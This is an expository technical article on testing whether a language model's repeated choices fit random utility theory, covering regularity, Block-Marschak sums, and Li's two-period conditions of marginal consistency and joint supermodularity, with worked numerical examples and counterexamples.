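# Testing whether a language model's choices over two periods fit random utility

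## Choice probabilities and random utility

In economics and mathematical psychology, a random utility model explains why choices vary from one occasion to the next by attributing all the variation to the chooser's ranking of the options. On each occasion, a ranking is drawn at random from a fixed probability distribution, and the chooser takes the available option that ranks highest. Psychologists and economists developed the theory for human choosers, and a good deal of applied economics relies on it.

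A language model can also make different choices when asked the same question again, because it computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and the software that runs it usually draws from those probabilities. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) treats a model's choice as a distribution over the alternatives and points out that variability alone does not indicate irrational choice. Randomly drawn rankings cannot account for every pattern of variation, however many rankings there are to draw from, because the same distribution over rankings has to produce the choice frequencies for every set of options, and choice frequencies can easily fail that requirement.

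Given a finite set of options, a menu is the subset offered at one decision. A stochastic choice function gives the probability ρ(x, A) of choosing each option x from each menu A. A strict ranking orders all the options from best to worst without ties. Random utility holds when a single probability distribution over strict rankings reproduces the choice probabilities on every menu, meaning that ρ(x, A) equals the total probability of the rankings that place x above everything else in A. These definitions follow *An Axiomatization of Stochastic Utility* (Li, 2021), which extends them to two successive periods.

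Random utility theory does not need numerical utilities, because only their order affects a choice. Saito (2019) proves in *Lecture Note on the Theory of Random Utility Models* that distributions over utility functions and distributions over rankings generate the same stochastic choice functions. Ties in utility must have probability zero, since otherwise the probabilities of choosing each option in a pair would add up to more than one.

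Suppose, for example, three rankings of a, b and c each have probability 1/3: a over b over c, b over c over a, and c over a over b. Two of the three place a over b, so the chooser takes a from {a, b} with probability 2/3. Likewise, the chooser takes b from {b, c} and c from {a, c}, each with probability 2/3. Each option has probability 1/3 of being chosen from the full menu {a, b, c}.

### A population or a single chooser

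The distribution over rankings has two interpretations. In the population interpretation, there are many choosers, each with one fixed ranking, and the probability of a ranking is the share of the population that holds it. Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026) frame the question this way in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*. In the single-chooser interpretation, there is one agent, observed many times, whose ranking changes from occasion to occasion. The mathematics is the same in both cases, and Stoye (2019), in *Revealed Stochastic Preference*, describes both as drawing a deterministic "choice type" and then carrying out that type's choices. Repeated runs of one language model under one setting most naturally fit the single-chooser interpretation.

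The readings differ on how much a good fit is worth. If the three equally likely rankings describe three equal groups of people, everyone has a consistent ranking and the cycle (a usually beats b, b usually beats c, c usually beats a) appears only in the totals, whereas if they describe one agent, that agent's own choices form the cycle. In *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023) raise this objection to economists who regard any random utility model as the behaviour of a rational individual. Their example is a politician who, on the same set of issues, speaks as a committed republican or as a socialist according to a coin toss. The politician's behaviour fits random utility perfectly, but most people would call it inconsistent. Ok and Tserenjigmid also found the problem in data from earlier choice experiments, where four of 26 human subjects made choices that fitted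 random utility but violated even weak stochastic transitivity, the condition that if a beats b at least half the time and b beats c at least half the time, then a beats c at least half the time.

Random utility therefore seems a fairly permissive standard for a single agent. Passing shows that some fixed mixture of rankings, possibly a strange one, could have produced the choices. Failing is more informative because it rules out every fixed mixture of rankings.

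### Regularity

The simplest violation of random utility occurs when adding an option to a menu makes an existing option more likely to be chosen. A ranking that puts x first in a large menu also puts x first in any smaller menu that contains x. The rankings that favour x in the large menu are therefore a subset of those that favour x in the small one, so under random utility, adding options can never raise the probability of choosing x. This condition, called regularity, requires ρ(x, A) ≥ ρ(x, B) whenever x is in A and A is contained in B.

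Suppose that a language model chooses a with probability 0.5 from {a, b} and with probability 0.6 from {a, b, c}. Under random utility, the rankings that place a above both b and c must have a total probability of 0.6. But all of those rankings place a above b, and the rankings that do so have a total probability of only 0.5. No distribution over rankings can produce both choice probabilities, so something other than a ranking must affect the model's choices. For instance, adding c may make a look better by comparison.

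*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) gives a similar example with two people who each choose at random. One picks x from {x, y} with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.7, for an average of 0.45. Adding z to the menu raises their probabilities for x to 0.3 and 0.8, and the average to 0.55. A population of deterministic choosers cannot produce that rise, however diverse its members. Averaging did not cause it, because each person already violates regularity alone, and an average of two functions that satisfy regularity must also satisfy it. Averaging does create a reversal that neither person shows alone, in which y is chosen more often than x from the pair but x is chosen more than half the time from all three.

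With up to three options, regularity is also sufficient, so any stochastic choice function that satisfies it has exactly one random utility representation. Only one ranking, a over b over c, places b above c without placing b first, so its probability must be ρ(b, {b, c}) − ρ(b, {a, b, c}). Each of the six rankings of three options has a probability of this form, a two-option choice probability minus a three-option one, and regularity guarantees that none of the six is negative.

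### Block-Marschak sums

With four options this no longer works. Consider the following probabilities, together with an even split (0.5 each) on every menu of two.

| Menu | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c, d} | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| {a, b, c} | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | – |
| {a, b, d} | 0.4 | 0.3 | – | 0.3 |
| {a, c, d} | 0.4 | – | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| {b, c, d} | – | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

No option ever gains from an addition to the menu, so regularity holds throughout. Now follow a as its menu grows from {a, b}. Adding c lowers its probability from 0.5 to 0.4, so the rankings with a above b but c above a must have a total probability of 0.1. Adding d alone also costs a 0.1, which gives the same total for the rankings with a above b but d above a. Adding both costs a 0.3. But the rankings in which at least one of c and d stands above a, with a still above b, can have a total of at most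 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The shortfall is what the alternating sum picks up:

0.5 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.2 = −0.1

Under random utility, this number would have to be the probability that c and d both rank above a and a ranks above b. Two rankings meet this condition, c > d > a > b and d > c > a > b, and their combined probability would have to be −0.1, so random utility fails.

The general form of the calculation is the Block-Marschak sum, an alternating sum of choice probabilities over larger and larger menus. For an option x in a menu D it is

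K(x, D) = Σ (−1)^|E∖D| ρ(x, E), summed over all menus E that contain D.

The sign is plus when E adds an even number of options to D and minus when it adds an odd number. Saito shows that under random utility, K(x, D) is the probability that everything outside D ranks above x and x ranks above the rest of D. The proof takes the rankings that make x best in D and groups them by the full set of options that x beats. These groups do not overlap, so ρ(x, D) is the sum of their probabilities. The alternating signs then cancel every group except the one in which x beats only the other members of D.

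Since probabilities cannot be negative, random utility requires every Block-Marschak sum to be non-negative. Block and Marschak proved this in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* (1959). Falmagne proved the converse in 1978, showing that if every sum is non-negative, some distribution over rankings reproduces the data. Together these results give the static theorem, which states that a stochastic choice function on all menus satisfies random utility if and only if all its Block-Marschak sums are non-negative.

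Falmagne's half is harder to prove because the sums fix only the probabilities of sets of rankings, and weights must still be found for the individual rankings. A later argument, which Fiorini published in 2004 and Chang and colleagues use for their algorithms, makes it easier to see why suitable weights exist. Each ranking corresponds to a path that starts at the empty set and adds the options one at a time, from worst to best. Each step adds some option x and arrives at some menu D. Let K(x, D) be the probability flowing along that step. The flow is balanced, meaning that the flow into each intermediate menu equals the flow out of it. A balanced, non-negative flow of one unit always splits into complete paths from the empty set to the full set, and each path is a ranking.

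The split of probability across rankings need not be unique. An even mixture of the rankings a > b > c > d and b > a > d > c gives the same choice probabilities on every menu as an even mixture of a > b > d > c and b > a > c > d, so we cannot distinguish them from choices made from one menu at a time. The mixtures differ in how preferences go together, because a preference for a over b always comes with a preference for c over d in the first and never does in the second.

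The theorem assumes data from every menu, which is difficult in practice. Ten options give 1,023 menus and 5,120 inequalities (n·2^(n−1) for n options), though there are far more possible rankings (3,628,800). When some menus are missing, the data fit random utility if and only if the missing probabilities can be filled in so that every sum is non-negative. Chang and colleagues used tests based on this fact and rejected random utility for both language models they examined.

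McFadden and Richter's Axiom of Revealed Stochastic Preference is an alternative that applies directly to incomplete data. Stoye's version covers every finite list of events of the form "the choice from this menu falls in this subset", with repeats allowed. The probabilities of the events in a list must not add up to more than the largest number of them that a single ranking can make true. The earlier example that violates regularity also violates this axiom. "b from {a, b}" has probability 0.5 and "a from {a, b, c}" has probability 0.6, which add up to 1.1, but a single ranking can make at most one of them true.

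### Random utility is weaker than logit

Much of the work on language models uses "random utility" to mean something narrower, usually the logit model. This model gives each option i a score u_i and sets its probability proportional to exp(u_i/τ), where τ controls how far the choices spread out. Adding independent Gumbel noise to each score and choosing the option with the highest total is equivalent. If the scores stay the same across menus, the noisy totals define a distribution over rankings, so logit is a special case of random utility.

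Logit also imposes independence of irrelevant alternatives, which random utility does not. Under logit, the ratio of two options' probabilities depends only on their own scores, so it must stay the same whatever else is on the menu. A mixture of rankings can violate this condition. Suppose the ranking a > b > c has probability 1/2, and b > c > a and c > b > a have probability 1/4 each, as might happen if b and c were near-copies of each other. From {a, b}, the two options are equally likely to be chosen. From {a, b, c}, a is twice as likely to be chosen as b, because c takes half of b's support and none of a's. These choices fit random utility by construction, so a failure of independence does not refute it.

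Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, observe that the standard rule by which language models turn internal scores into probabilities has the logit form, and they describe independence of irrelevant alternatives as an implication of "the random utility model". That implication holds for logit but not for random utility models in general. The logit form applies within a single prompt. The model computes new scores for each prompt, so the same two options can get different scores when the menu changes. Buchanan and Foster therefore treat constant odds across menus as an empirical question. A language model could follow the logit rule exactly on every prompt and still violate regularity from one menu to the next.

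Buchanan and Foster add a strictly worse asset, which a sensible chooser would almost never pick. If its probability of being chosen is zero, any shift in the odds between the two original options means that one of them has gained probability, which violates regularity. If its probability is small but positive, regularity allows only a small shift in the odds. Testing regularity therefore requires checking whether either original option's probability rose, not just whether the odds changed.

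A single agent can draw different rankings on different occasions, as the coin-tossing politician does, so a mixture can describe one agent as well as a population. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) overlooks this. It fits a plain logit model instead of a mixed logit, in which the weights on an option's attributes vary across individuals, on the ground that it studies one language model setting and not a population.

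*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses the term "random utility models" only for models with fixed scores plus independent, identically distributed noise. All such models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if a beats b and b beats c at least half the time, a beats c with at least the larger of those two frequencies. The three equally likely rankings from the start of this section violate that condition but satisfy random utility in the general sense. Evidence against strong stochastic transitivity is therefore evidence against noise around one underlying ranking, but a mixture of several rankings might still fit.

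## Stochastic utility over two periods and marginal consistency

When the same chooser makes two choices in a row, the first often helps predict the second. Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019) study such sequences in *Dynamic Random Utility*, and their slides on the paper use voting as an example. If political preferences last, someone who voted Republican in 2016 is more likely to vote Republican in 2020 than someone who voted Democrat in 2016. The first vote helps predict the second because it reveals a lasting preference that the observer cannot see directly, even if it did not cause the second vote.

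Frick and colleagues prove that maximising a randomly changing utility restricts choices across periods as well as within them, however the utility changes. Applying the static theorem to each period separately would miss the restrictions across periods. In their framework, the first choice can determine the second menu. For example, a customer who buys the old phone today has nothing left to choose tomorrow, while one who waits can choose between the old phone and a new one.

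Li instead uses exogenous menu selection, where the experimenter sets both menus regardless of what the chooser does. The data can therefore include every second menu after every first choice. When choices determine menus, many menus never follow a given choice, and Frick and colleagues add lotteries over options partly to get around this.

### One distribution over pairs of rankings

Li's setting has a finite set of options for each period. The two sets may be identical or have nothing in common. In most of the examples below, the first-period options are a, b and c, and the second-period options are x, y and z. The experimenter offers a first menu A and the chooser takes an option s. The experimenter then offers a second menu B and the chooser takes an option t. Two kinds of probability describe the results:

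- ρ₁(s, A) is the probability of taking s from A in the first period.
- ρ₂(t, B | A, s) is the probability of taking t from B in the second period, given that the chooser took s from A in the first.

So ρ₂ is a whole family of stochastic choice functions, one for each combination of first menu and first choice. If the chooser never takes s from A, there are no data on what happens next. Li allows the missing probabilities to have any values, which is harmless because his conditions always multiply them by ρ₁(s, A), which is zero. The product of the two probabilities is the joint probability of the two choices:

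p(s, A; t, B) = ρ₁(s, A) × ρ₂(t, B | A, s)

Stochastic utility holds when a single joint distribution μ over pairs of strict rankings, one for each period, reproduces all of these probabilities. That is, p(s, A; t, B) must equal the probability under μ that the first ranking puts s at the top of A and the second puts t at the top of B.

The two rankings in a pair can differ, and μ can correlate them in any way. It may put all its weight on pairs whose two rankings are the same. Kashaev and Aguiar (2022), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Dynamic Random Utility Models*, describe this perfect correlation over time as a strict assumption of Afriat's classical approach to consumer choice, and their model drops it. At the other extreme, the two rankings may be independent, so the first choice carries no information about the second. Between these extremes, the chooser might keep the first ranking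 with some fixed probability and otherwise draw a new one.

Stochastic utility over two periods allows even a complete reversal of preferences. Suppose a chooser is equally likely to rank a over b or b over a in the first period, and always has the opposite ranking in the second. Offered {a, b} twice, this chooser never takes the same option both times. A distribution over pairs of rankings, with probability 1/2 on each of the two pairs that reverse, reproduces this behaviour exactly.

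However, μ cannot depend on the menus or the choices. It is as if one draw settles both rankings before the chooser sees either menu. Kashaev and Aguiar note the same restriction in their model, where the distribution of utilities may not depend on the sequence of budgets the consumer faces. Both of Li's conditions follow from this restriction.

### Marginal consistency

Take a second menu B and an option t in it. For a given first menu A, adding up the joint probabilities over all the possible first choices gives the overall probability that the chooser takes t from B:

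P(t, B; A) = Σ ρ₁(s, A) × ρ₂(t, B | A, s), summed over all s in A

Marginal consistency requires P(t, B; A) to be the same for every first menu A.

Stochastic utility implies this by the law of total probability, under which the probability of an event can be found by splitting it into cases that do not overlap and adding their probabilities. Each first-period ranking puts exactly one option at the top of A, so the rankings can be grouped by that option. The term for s is the probability that the first-period ranking puts s at the top of A and the second-period ranking puts t at the top of B. Adding these terms over every s in A gives the probability that the second-period ranking puts t at the top of B. A different first menu would group the first-period rankings differently, but the total would be the same.

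Li does not need a matching condition that the first choice be independent of the second menu, because the form of his data guarantees it. The experimenter records the first choice before offering the second menu, B, so ρ₁ does not depend on B. After any first choice, the probabilities of the options in B add up to one, so summing the joint probabilities over t gives ρ₁(s, A) for every B.

With other kinds of data, the second direction has to be tested. *Correlated choice* (Chambers, Masatlioglu and Turansick, 2024) starts from the probability of each pair of choices given a pair of menus. The choices may come from two people, such as two senators voting, or from one person at two times. The paper's marginality condition requires that the overall probabilities of each choice not depend on the other menu. With two senators, either senator's probabilities could depend on the other's menu. Marginality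 could also fail for a single chooser who learned the second menu in advance and took it into account in the first choice. A single function ρ₁ could not describe such a chooser.

### History dependence without a violation

Suppose the chooser takes a from {a, b} with probability 0.6 and from {a, c} with probability 0.8. The second menu is always {x, y}, and the choices are as follows.

| First menu | First choice | Probability | x from {x, y} afterwards | Joint probability |
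|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | a | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| {a, b} | b | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| {a, c} | a | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| {a, c} | c | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |

The overall probability of x is 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54 after the first menu {a, b} and 0.48 + 0.06 = 0.54 after {a, c}, so marginal consistency holds. But the data are history dependent, because the chooser is much more likely to take x after a than after b or c. The probability of x after a also depends on which menu a was chosen from, which might look like evidence that the first menu affected the chooser's later preferences.

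In fact, a fixed distribution over pairs of rankings accounts for everything in the table:

| First-period ranking | Probability | Probability that the second ranking puts x over y |
|---|---|---|
| a > b > c | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| b > a > c | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| b > c > a | 0.2 | 0.3 |

From {a, b}, the chooser takes a only under the ranking a > b > c, so the probability of x afterwards is 0.7. From {a, c}, the chooser also takes a under b > a > c, where the probability of x is only 0.3. Weighted by the rankings' probabilities, the average probability of x after this choice is (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) / 0.8 = 0.6. It is lower because taking a over c is weaker evidence that a is the chooser's favourite than taking a over b, and so weaker evidence that the chooser will then prefer x.

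History dependence is therefore compatible with stochastic utility. *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (2026) explains that, in the continuous-time version of the theory, history dependence arises because past choices reveal information about hidden preferences without affecting them.

Suppose one number changes, so that the chooser takes x with probability 0.7 after a, whichever menu a came from, and 0.3 after anything else. The overall probability of x is still 0.54 when the first menu is {a, b}, but it is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62 when the first menu is {a, c}. There is no stochastic utility representation, because the probability that the second ranking puts x over y would have to equal both numbers. Choices like these could arise if taking a made x more attractive, for example.

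Testing each period separately would not reveal the problem. The first-period probabilities are the same as before, and they fit random utility. The second period has only two options, and any probabilities over two options fit random utility.

A first menu with only one option helps explain why the second set of data fails. If the menu is {a}, the chooser has to take a, so the choice reveals nothing about the first ranking. Under stochastic utility, the probability of x must then be at its overall level, which is 0.54 in the first example. The same is true for {b} and {c}. So if the probability of x depended only on the first choice and not on the menu, it would have to be 0.54 after every first choice, and there would be no history dependence. Under stochastic utility, any effect of the first choice on the second must therefore vary with the first menu, because the menu determines how much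 the choice reveals.

Frick and colleagues use similar reasoning for a condition they call contraction history independence. Suppose that adding an option to the first-period menu leaves the probability of choosing a unchanged. Every ranking that puts a at the top of the larger menu also puts it at the top of the smaller one. Since the two sets of rankings have the same probability, they can differ only by rankings with probability zero. We therefore learn the same thing about the ranking when a is chosen from either menu, so the second-period choice probabilities after a must also be the same.

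In their example, relabelled here, 80% of customers take a from {a, b} and 20% take b. When c is added, 5% of all customers move from b to c, and none move from a. In the second period, all customers choose between a and b. Those who took a the first time take it again 90% of the time, with or without c on the first menu. Among those who took b, the share who switch to a rises from 60% to 65% when c is added, because the customers who left for c take a only 45% of the time. These figures also satisfy marginal consistency, since a's overall share in the second period is 84% either way.

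### Joint Block-Marschak sums

Chambers and colleagues prove that joint choice data satisfy marginal consistency exactly when some assignment of weights to pairs of rankings reproduces them. The weights add up to one, but some may be negative, so marginal consistency does not guarantee that the weights in μ are probabilities. Li's other condition limits these negative weights.

The condition extends the Block-Marschak sum to two periods. For an option s in a first menu A and an option t in a second menu B, the joint Block-Marschak sum is

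K(s, A; t, B) = Σ (−1)^(|A′∖A| + |B′∖B|) p(s, A′; t, B′), summed over all first menus A′ that contain A and all second menus B′ that contain B.

The sign depends on the total number of options added to the two menus. Chambers and colleagues warn against counting pairs of options instead. Two menus of two options each give four pairs, and adding one option to each menu makes nine. Counting the five new pairs would give a minus sign, but the correct sign is plus because two options were added.

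Under stochastic utility, the joint sum is the probability that s is below everything outside A and above the rest of A in the first ranking, and t is below everything outside B and above the rest of B in the second. Li's proof follows the static one, except that he groups pairs of rankings by which alternatives are below s in the first ranking and which are below t in the second.

In the passing example, the ranking b > a > c puts a above c but below b, so the relevant first menu is {a, c}. The joint probability of choosing a from {a, c} and then x is 0.48. From {a, b, c}, the chooser takes a only under a > b > c, so the joint probability of a and then x is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. If x and y are the only options in the second period, there are no larger second menus to consider, and the joint sum is 0.48 − 0.42 = 0.06. This matches the table of rankings, where b > a > c has probability 0.2 and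 x is chosen with probability 0.3 given that ranking, which gives 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

Under stochastic utility, each joint sum equals a probability, so all the joint sums must be non-negative. This requirement includes the static requirements for each period. When the second menu contains every option, adding up the joint sums over the second-period options gives the ordinary Block-Marschak sums for ρ₁. Adding up the joint sums over all first menus that contain A gives ρ₁(s, A) times the ordinary sums for second-period choices after s is chosen from A. So if the joint sums are all non-negative, the first-period choices fit random utility, and so do the second-period choices after each first menu and choice.

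This condition does not include marginal consistency. In the failing example, the second-period probabilities depend on the first choice but not on the first menu, so each joint sum is the product of a first-period Block-Marschak sum and a second-period one. If the first-period choices still come from the three rankings in the table, both factors are non-negative. The example therefore passes this condition, and only the comparison of 0.54 with 0.62 reveals the violation.

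There are a great many joint sums. With ten options in each period, the 5,120 ordinary sums become about 26 million joint ones.

### Joint supermodularity with three options

With three options in each period, the condition is small enough to write out. The joint sums that matter start from a menu of two options in each period, and each has four terms. For a from {a, b} and x from {x, y}, the condition is

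p(a, {a, b}; x, {x, y}) + p(a, {a, b, c}; x, {x, y, z}) ≥ p(a, {a, b}; x, {x, y, z}) + p(a, {a, b, c}; x, {x, y})

The left side has the joint probabilities for the two small menus and the two large ones, and the right side has those for one small menu and one large. Li calls this joint supermodularity. Each of the 36 pairs of rankings (six rankings per period) has one such inequality. Here, the left side minus the right is the probability of the pair c > a > b and z > x > y.

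In a single period with three options, regularity is enough for random utility. The natural two-period version is monotonicity, which means adding options to either menu never raises the joint probability of the two choices. Monotonicity is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose the chooser takes a with probability 0.40 from {a, b} and 0.20 from {a, b, c}, and then chooses as follows.

| First menu | Second menu | x after a | Joint probability of a and x |
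|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | {x, y} | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| {a, b} | {x, y, z} | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| {a, b, c} | {x, y} | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| {a, b, c} | {x, y, z} | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The joint probability falls whenever either menu grows, as monotonicity requires. But joint supermodularity fails, because 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 is less than 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.30.

No joint distribution can produce these numbers. When the first menu is {a, b, c}, adding z to the second menu lowers the joint probability of a and x from 0.12 to 0.05. The pairs of rankings that put a at the top of {a, b, c} in the first period and have z > x > y in the second must therefore have a total probability of 0.07. All of these pairs also put a at the top of {a, b}, so the drop should be at least 0.07 when the first menu is {a, b}, but it is only 0.20 − 0.18 = 0.02. The pair c > a > b and z > x > y would need a probability of 0.02 − 0.07 =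 −0.05.

Checking marginal consistency might not reveal this violation, because we can fill in the probabilities for the remaining choices and menus so that marginal consistency and monotonicity hold everywhere but joint supermodularity still fails. Given this and the failing example above, a two-period test has to check both of Li's conditions.

Li's 2021 draft expressed the inequality as a ratio and called it stochastic regularity. The ratio compares how much the first-period probability of a falls when the first menu is enlarged with how much the effect of enlarging the second menu changes. Multiplying out the ratio gives joint supermodularity, which is easier to use with real data because it is still defined when the ratio's denominator is zero.

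### Building the joint distribution

Joint non-negativity and marginal consistency are necessary for stochastic utility with any number of options. They are also sufficient when at least one period has three options or fewer. They are not sufficient in general, although Li's 2021 draft stated that they were. The proof of sufficiency constructs a distribution over pairs of rankings from the joint sums.

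With three options in each period, each of the 36 pairs of rankings has its own joint sum, which we take as the pair's probability. Joint non-negativity ensures that none of these probabilities is negative. The remaining step uses marginal consistency to check that they add up to the choice probabilities in the data.

Take a from the full menu {a, b, c}, followed by x from some second menu B. Two first-period rankings put a at the top, a > b > c and a > c > b, so their joint probabilities with x must add up to p(a, {a, b, c}; x, B). The joint probability of a > b > c and x is the amount that b loses when a joins the first menu {b, c}:

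p(b, {b, c}; x, B) − p(b, {a, b, c}; x, B)

The joint probability of a > c > b and x is the same expression with c in place of b. The two positive terms add up to the overall probability of x after the first menu {b, c}. The two negative terms take away the overall probability of x after {a, b, c}, except for the part in which the first choice was a. So the sum is

p(a, {a, b, c}; x, B) + P(x, B; {b, c}) − P(x, B; {a, b, c})

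Marginal consistency makes the last two terms cancel, leaving the required joint probability. Without it, the probabilities assigned to the rankings would not reproduce the choice probabilities. The corresponding check for the second period needs no extra condition, because the second-period probabilities after each first choice sum to one.

If the second period has more than three options, the joint sums still determine the second-period choice probabilities given each first-period ranking, but they no longer determine the probability of each second-period ranking. In the passing example, the joint probability of b > a > c and x is 0.06, and the probability of b > a > c is 0.2, so the probability of x given that ranking is 0.06/0.2 = 0.3. Repeating this calculation for every second-period menu and option gives a complete stochastic choice function for the second period, conditional on b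 > a > c.

Joint non-negativity implies that this conditional choice function has non-negative Block-Marschak sums. It follows from Falmagne's theorem that some distribution over second-period rankings reproduces the conditional choice function. Multiplying each of these conditional distributions by the probability of its first-period ranking gives the joint distribution μ. If the first period has more than three options and the second does not, the same method works with the periods swapped.

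### When the joint distribution is unique

With three options in each period and data from all the menus, only one μ is possible, because each pair of rankings must have the probability given by its joint sum. The data therefore determine how the two rankings are related. For example, if the options are the same in both periods, adding the six joint sums for pairs of identical rankings gives the probability that the second ranking is the same as the first.

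With more options, μ may not be unique. Static random utility already has this problem, and Li points out that it carries over to two periods. If two distributions over first-period rankings produce the same choices, combining either with the same independent second-period distribution gives the same two-period data.

The static case gave two indistinguishable mixtures, the first of a > b > c > d and b > a > d > c, and the second of a > b > d > c and b > a > c > d. Suppose the chooser faces these four options in both periods and draws the two rankings independently. If both draws come from the first mixture, the chooser has the same ranking in both periods half the time. If the first draw comes from the first mixture and the second draw from the second, the chooser never has the same ranking twice, because the mixtures have no ranking in common. Both cases give identical choice probabilities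 for every pair of menus, so they can't be distinguished with any amount of two-period choice data.

Correlation between the periods can remove the ambiguity. Suppose that a > b > c > d always occurs with a preference for x over y in the second period, and b > a > d > c always occurs with a preference for y over x. When the chooser later picks x, the first-period choices all follow a > b > c > d, and no other mixture of rankings could produce them. The same is true of b > a > d > c when the chooser later picks y. The choices from both periods therefore fit only one joint distribution, even though the first-period choices alone fit more than one mixture of rankings.

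*Correlated choice* relies on a static uniqueness result by Turansick (2022), which gives necessary and sufficient conditions for choice data to have only one random utility representation. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) reviews other results that obtain uniqueness by restricting which rankings are allowed. For instance, Gul and Pesendorfer (2006) showed that the distribution is unique if the options are lotteries and every preference in the mixture follows expected utility. Suleymanov (2024) instead picks out one distribution, called branching-independent, from those that fit the data. Every stochastic choice function that satisfies random utility has exactly one branching-independent distribution. This gives researchers a standard way to report a result, but other distributions may fit the same choices equally well.

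## Why the two conditions are not always sufficient

The lack of a unique representation affects how researchers report their results and also leaves a gap in the characterisation. Li had claimed that joint non-negativity and marginal consistency are always sufficient, and had conjectured the same for more than two periods. He withdrew the claim in a June 2022 revision. The corrected theorem covers two periods when the first-period set has three options, and longer sequences when the set in every period except the last has three.

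Given the correction, a violation of either condition still rules out stochastic utility, but satisfying both does not always establish it. When both periods have four or more options, choices can satisfy both conditions even though no joint distribution over pairs of rankings could produce them.

### A counterexample with four menu pairs

Chambers and colleagues give a small example. The first-period menus are {a, b} and {c, d}, and the second-period menus are {w, x} and {y, z}. For each pairing of a first-period menu with a second-period menu, only two combinations of choices occur, each with probability 0.5.

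| First menu | Second menu | Choices that occur |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | {w, x} | a then w, or b then x |
| {a, b} | {y, z} | a then y, or b then z |
| {c, d} | {w, x} | c then w, or d then x |
| {c, d} | {y, z} | c then z, or d then y |

The chooser takes each option half the time, whatever the other menu is, so marginal consistency holds. Two choices match if both are the first option listed in their menus or both are the second. The choices always match in the first three rows and never in the last.

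Suppose a joint distribution over pairs of rankings produced these choices. The first row implies that a ranks above b exactly when w ranks above x. The second row implies that a ranks above b exactly when y ranks above z, and the third implies that w ranks above x exactly when c ranks above d. Together, these rows imply that c ranks above d exactly when y ranks above z. The last row implies the opposite, so no such distribution exists.

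The example fails even a weaker requirement than stochastic utility, one that does not assume the chooser has rankings. A choice rule is any way of picking one option from every menu, whether or not a ranking could produce it. Chambers and colleagues call choices stochastically separable if some probability distribution over pairs of choice rules, one for each period, reproduces them. Stochastic utility is the special case in which every rule comes from a ranking.

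Kashaev, Plávala and Aguiar (2024), in *Entangled vs. Separable Choice*, measure failures of this kind with the CHSH sum, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt. For each pair of menus, let E be the probability that the two choices match minus the probability that they do not. The sum adds E for the first three rows of the table and subtracts it for the last:

E₁ + E₂ + E₃ − E₄

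To find its limit, take a single pair of choice rules and score each choice +1 if it is the first option listed and −1 if it is the second. Let s and t be the scores for {a, b} and {c, d}, and u and v the scores for {w, x} and {y, z}. Each E is then the product of two scores, and the sum is

su + sv + tu − tv = s(u + v) + t(u − v)

Since u and v are either equal or opposite, one bracket is zero and the other is 2 or −2. The sum is therefore 2 or −2 for every pair of choice rules. Any joint distribution over such pairs gives an average of these values, which cannot exceed 2. In the example, the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 − (−1) = 4.

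The matching need not be perfect. If the choices match with probability m in the first three rows and fail to match with probability m in the last, the sum is 4(2m − 1), which exceeds 2 when m is above 0.75.

With two binary menus in each period, Kashaev and colleagues show that marginal consistency and the CHSH inequalities are together necessary and sufficient for separability. There are four inequalities, one for each position of the minus sign, and each sum must lie between −2 and 2. Because {a, b} and {c, d} have no options in common, any choices from them fit some ranking. The same is true of the second period's menus, so the inequalities also give an exact test of stochastic utility on these four menu pairs.

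Kashaev and colleagues have in mind two people in separate rooms, who could produce the table only by communicating in secret. A single chooser making both choices only needs to remember the first. It could choose at random from the first menu and then match that choice, except that after {c, d} it makes the opposite choice when offered {y, z}. Its preference between y and z would then depend on the first menu as well as on the first choice. This would not show up in the overall probabilities, because the chooser would still take y half the time after either menu.

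### Negative weights

Marginal consistency holds exactly when we can reproduce the choices by assigning weights, possibly negative, to pairs of rankings. Such an assignment is called a signed measure. The following weights on pairs of choice rules reproduce the choices in the example.

| From {a, b} | From {c, d} | From {w, x} | From {y, z} | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | c | w | y | 1/4 |
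| a | c | w | z | 1/4 |
| a | d | w | y | 1/4 |
| a | d | w | z | −1/4 |
| b | d | x | z | 1/4 |
| b | d | x | y | 1/4 |
| b | c | x | z | 1/4 |
| b | c | x | y | −1/4 |

The weights add up to one. The probability of c and then z is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, from the second and seventh rows. The probability of c and then y is 1/4 − 1/4 = 0, from the first and last rows. Every other joint probability is also correct. Each row could equally be a pair of rankings, such as a > b > c > d with w > x > y > z for the first row.

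In slides on their paper, Chambers and colleagues show how to find such weights by subtraction. In their example, the joint probability of a and w is 0.2, so they give the rule that takes a, c, w and y a weight of 0.2 and subtract it from the data. This also reduces the joint probability of c and w from 0.15 to −0.05, which later steps correct. Once they have reduced the amounts for the first pair of menus to zero, marginal consistency ensures that the amounts left for each of the other pairs sum to zero in every row and column. They can then cancel these amounts by adding weight to some rules and removing the same weight from others.

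Chambers and colleagues prove that signed weights over rankings can reproduce any single-period stochastic choice function, including one that violates regularity. If negative weights are allowed, random utility therefore places no restriction on choices in one period, and the only restriction it places on choices over two periods is marginal consistency.

Joint non-negativity does not fully make up for this. It requires certain sets of ranking pairs to have non-negative total weight, but a set can meet this requirement even if some of its pairs have negative weights.

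### Extending the example to every menu

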